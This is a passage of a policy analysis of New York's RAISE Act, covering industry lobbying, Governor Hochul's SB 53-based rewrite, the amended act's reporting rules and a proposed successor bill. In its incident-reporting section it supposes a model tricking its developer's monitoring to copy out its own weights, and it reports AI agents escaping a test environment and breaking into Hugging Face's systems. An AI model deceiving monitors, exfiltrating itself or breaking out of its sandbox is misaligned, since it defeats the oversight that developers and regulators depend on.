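The super PAC Leading the Future had far more money, with over $100 million to spend on races around the country. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend without limit on elections as long as it stays independent of the candidates. Leading the Future's funders included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Bores was by then running for Congress, and on 17 November the group's leaders accused him of "ideological and politically motivated legislation", as Newsio's *AI industry backed super PAC targets New York Democrat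 in opening shot* (2025) reported. The group's first ad against him came out in the week of the redline.

The Democratic primary was still more than six months away, so Lapowsky suggested that the ad may also have been aimed at Hochul, who faced her own election. One of Lapowsky's sources had a "gut reaction" that the super PAC had scared the governor, which is plausible but only a hunch. San Francisco Public Press reports that the group donated to Hochul's campaign, while Dayen mentions a donation only from Conway, one of the group's backers.

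No published account attributes any of this spending to Tech:NYC. The known link is through Conway, who was supporting Leading the Future and, like Samuels, helped Hochul raise money in San Francisco. Gounardes later told San Francisco Public Press that much of the pressure he felt during the final talks came from venture capitalists, and he named Andreessen Horowitz.

WSHU reported that dozens of parents, organised by the Tech Oversight Project, had pleaded with Hochul to sign the bill with minimal changes. One of them, Mary Rodee, had lost her teenage son to suicide after an online extortion scam.

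### Where the AI developers stood

Some developers disagreed with their trade groups, and some dealt with Bores directly. According to *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores* (a16z is Andreessen Horowitz's nickname), Bores said he had consulted large AI firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic while drafting the bill and had removed some provisions as a result of these negotiations. At least some of the softening before June therefore did not result from Tech:NYC's lobbying.

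Anthropic had criticised the RAISE Act in June. But San Francisco Public Press found that it was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, after spending $200,000 on lobbying over that bill, so it ended up backing the same text as Tech:NYC. Even so, it does not seem to have regarded Bores as an enemy. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported that by June 2026, groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million supporting his run for Congress, while Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million against him.

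OpenAI's president, Brockman, helped to fund the super PAC, but his donation does not establish the company's view of the bill. Google's and Meta's lobbying filings do not give their positions. Meta belonged to the AI Alliance, as IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* noted. The alliance warned that developers would probably withhold advanced models from New York, a harder line than Tech:NYC was taking by December.

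These differences may help explain why the association settled on SB 53. Its largest members had to follow that law in California anyway, so a New York copy would cost them little, and Tech:NYC could support it without asking any of them to defend either a veto or the bill as passed.

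## The governor's rewrite and the amended act, December 2025 to December 2026

Hochul sent her redline of the RAISE Act back to the legislature on 9 December 2025. She had crossed out the whole bill and replaced it almost word for word with California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. She then had ten days, not counting Sunday, to sign or veto the bill.

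SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and the law bars employers from punishing workers who report catastrophic risks, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

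The redline dropped the ban on risky releases. A large developer would have had to publish its safety test results, but Lapowsky pointed out that it could still have released a model that failed the tests. The redline also used revenue instead of spending on computing to determine which companies it covered. It left out the clause on distilled models, which the sponsors had partly aimed at Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. The redline still covered any Chinese developer with enough revenue, so the claim by one of Lapowsky's sources that "they just let China off the hook" is too sweeping.

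Axios listed the incident reporting requirement among the things Hochul had removed, while Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* reported that her text gave companies 15 days to report incidents. Route Fifty is probably right, since the redline copied SB 53, which has a 15-day rule.

At first, Hochul treated the redline as her best offer, and legislators rejected it. She had reportedly threatened a veto unless she got California's text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Both houses had passed the bill by more than the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, but New York's legislature hardly ever overrides a governor, so the threat was serious.

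They settled in time for Hochul to sign on 19 December. California's text remained the base, and the sponsors won back some of their provisions. In her signing memo, Hochul wrote that the bill as drafted "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". NetChoice and lobbyists for AI companies had also complained that its standards were vague, though Hochul's lawyers could easily have reached that view on their own.

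Under the memo's text, as reproduced by Davis Wright Tremaine, developers of open models could also describe the limits of what they knew when reporting an incident that involved a model modified by an outsider. The amended act's section on incident reports has no such clause, but it does not stop developers from describing those limits.

The legislature carried out the deal through a chapter amendment, S8828 in the Senate and A9449 in the Assembly. The official text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the sponsors' version and replaces it with one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

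The act that Hochul signed in December was due to take effect after 90 days, on 19 March. So the sponsors' original text was apparently in force for eight days, until the amendment moved the effective date.

### What the sponsors won back

Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, as in the passed bill. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or earlier if it learns enough to reasonably believe one has. According to Route Fifty, the redline would have required companies to report an incident only if it had definitely happened.

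The sponsors also changed some of the wording on safety frameworks. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" various risks. Hochul's text used "approaches" instead of "handles" and did not require detail. The change matters because a vague framework is hard to break, and the attorney general can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework.

The same rule replaces a small part of the lost release ban. If a company promises in its framework not to release a model that fails a certain test, then releasing the model anyway is a violation. But the company writes the promise itself and can weaken it later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

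The sponsors recovered little on fines. The redline capped them at $1 million, and the amended act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, each a tenth of the amount in the passed bill.

The largest gain was a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which has regulated cybersecurity in the financial industry for almost a decade. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office, renew it at least every two years and share the office's costs. A developer that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day. The office can also write rules to implement the act and consider requiring more reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that California's law gives no agency such broad rulemaking power.

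The table compares the four texts. By December Tech:NYC was asking for a law closer to SB 53, which would include several of these changes. No public evidence shows that the association asked for any of them individually. It may not have wanted them all, since Lapowsky's sources said it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording.

| | Passed bill | Redline | Amended act | SB 53 | Did Tech:NYC ask for the change? |
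|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is regulated | Developers that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models | Main duties for frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Some duties for all frontier developers, most for those with revenue over $500 million | Same as amended act | Only by asking for a closer match with SB 53 |
| Release ban | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None | None | None | Only by asking for a closer match; other lobbyists attacked the ban directly |
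| Incident reporting | 72 hours; some incidents count before anyone is hurt | 15 days, after harm | 72 hours; most incidents count only after harm | 15 days; theft of weights counts only after injury | Not known for the 72 hours, which depart from SB 53; the narrower definition comes with a closer match |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation | Only by asking for a closer match; no request about amounts is known |
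| Oversight office | None; reports go to the attorney general and homeland security division | No new office reported | New office in the Department of Financial Services | No new office; reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | No known request; the office departs from SB 53 |

The new threshold helps some start-ups and covers others. Safe Superintelligence, the company with no revenue that Transformer had used as an example, would not be a large developer however much it spent on training, unless affiliated companies brought in enough revenue. If it trained a frontier model, it would still have to report incidents and publish a short transparency report when it released the model. But the attorney general can fine only large developers, so the company would not risk a fine by ignoring those duties.

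Unlike the passed bill, the amended act has no minimum training cost. If computing became cheap enough for a start-up to train a model with more than 10^26 operations for $60 million, the amended act would give that company the lighter duties, while the passed bill would not have covered it. Samuels had objected to the passed bill on behalf of small companies, but the version she welcomed could reach smaller ones.

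The amended act also exempts Empire AI, the research consortium named on Tech:NYC's 2024 tax return. Hochul had championed Empire AI and had her own reasons to protect it, and nothing connects Tech:NYC to the exemption.

### Stolen weights, with nobody hurt yet

Suppose a large developer discovers on the morning of Monday 4 January 2027 that someone has copied the weights of its best model. The thief can remove the model's safeguards and run it anywhere, but nobody has been hurt yet.

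Under the passed bill, the developer would probably have had to report the theft by Thursday morning. *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, by the law firm Hunton, explains that the 72-hour reporting period began when the developer learned of the theft. The New York State Senate's print of the bill also required the theft to be evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The theft would surely have met that condition if the developer's own tests had shown that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the model was weaker, the developer could have argued that the theft did not meet the condition.

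Under the amended act, the developer doesn't have to report the theft on Thursday, because theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". An October 2025 summary by Davis Wright Tremaine shows that California's definition uses the same words. Read literally, the 24-hour rule doesn't apply either, because it covers critical safety incidents that pose an imminent danger, and the theft isn't yet a critical safety incident.

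Suppose that somebody then uses the stolen model in an attack that injures people, and the developer finds out on 3 March. It must report to New York's new office by 6 March and to California by 18 March. If more injuries were imminent, both states would require it to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The deadline that the sponsors won back therefore brings this report forward by 12 days, but the authorities could still hear of the theft two months later than under the passed bill.

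New York makes an exception for a model that deceives its own developer. If a model tricked the company's monitoring system in order to copy out its own weights, and did so in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, the developer would have to report it even if nobody was hurt. Ordinary theft of the weights by a human hacker would not qualify for this exception.

StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a similar incident in July 2026, when a swarm of AI agents escaped from an internal testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. If the amended act had been in force, loss of control would have counted only if it had caused death or injury, so the duty to report would probably have depended on whether the agents had deceived their developer. The passed bill would have been much more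 likely to require a report, because it covered a frontier model acting on its own without a user's request, provided that this was evidence of increased risk.

The new office might be able to close the gap, since the act lets it consider "additional reporting" requirements. But a developer might object that the office cannot require by regulation what the legislature left out of the definition.

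### A copy of California's law or a stronger one

Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the signing the same day. It said that aligning the act "largely" with California's law was "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy" and would give companies that operate across state lines clearer expectations. It did not object to the 72-hour deadline or the new office, or claim credit for the rewrite.

Samuels had earlier made this argument for a de facto national standard, and it had some support outside the industry. Phillips-Robins and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, argued in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (2026) that the differences between the two laws were meaningful but minor, and that their convergence mattered more. Illinois has since passed a law on frontier models. Like the other two, it covers transparency, safety frameworks and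 incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank.

But New York might also have set a national standard by keeping the stricter bill the legislature passed, if the largest companies follow the strictest big state. A developer with a 15-day deadline in one state and a 72-hour deadline in another will probably build one reporting system around the shorter deadline.

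Critics complained that New York had added very little. One of Lapowsky's sources said that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and that the redline made it a ceiling. An article in the New York Law Journal (2025) judged the final deal similarly, concluding that the law did not go substantively further than SB 53. It also credited technology companies and other interested parties with getting Hochul to temper the bill. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told IAPP that both states' laws should be "the starting point, not the finish line".

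The sponsors disagreed. Gounardes told City & State that they had passed "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said they had proved that SB 53 was "merely a first step". New York's law is stronger than California's on deadlines, repeat fines and the regulator's powers, but the rewrite left out California's protections for whistleblowers.

The critics have the better case on the developers' main duties, because the frameworks, transparency reports and definition of an incident are largely the same as California's. New York's additions are mostly administrative, and their value depends on how the new office uses its powers.

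The federal government may still object to the New York and California laws even though they match. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought these two could be prime targets.

### The new office and a second bill

Hochul named the office DIGIT, short for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. On 21 September 2026 she announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Gilman had been head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake. Staff from the Department of Financial Services were already working on the law, and Hochul promised the office more full-time staff within months, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS,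 Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026).

DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act and other AI safety laws (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). She was still hiring staff for the unit.

No proposed rules from the department had become public by early December 2026, although it may have been drafting some. Tech:NYC's views on what the rules should contain are unknown. The association has good reason to take an interest, because rules could make New York's law differ more from California's without another vote in the legislature.

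At the end of October, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced S10731, which they call the RAISE Act 2.0 and which would go further than the amended act. It would apply to frontier developers that had spent more than $1 billion on development over three years. This would restore a spending test, with a much higher threshold than in 2025. State-licensed examiners would assess the companies' safety practices, reviving the idea of independent audits, which the sponsors dropped before the June 2025 vote.

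Other parts of the bill are new. Developers would have to report every quarter how much of their AI research they had automated, and report any significant increase in a model's risk within 72 hours. The 72-hour rule might cover the theft of a dangerous model's weights even if no one had been hurt yet. DIGIT could limit the computing power a developer used for training or automated research if necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities or restrict a model's deployment in New York. This would restore some of the protection the release ban had offered, but a judge would decide each case.

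The legislature's two-year session runs through the end of 2026, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce the bill in January. Hochul has not endorsed it, but her position has changed since the redline. In September she said she would look for ways to build on the RAISE Act and suggested the state could investigate safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI systems.

It is not clear whether Tech:NYC has taken a position on the new bill, S10731. The group seems likely to oppose it, because it supported the 2025 deal as a way to keep New York's rules close to California's, and S10731 would go well beyond the law that Tech:NYC welcomed.
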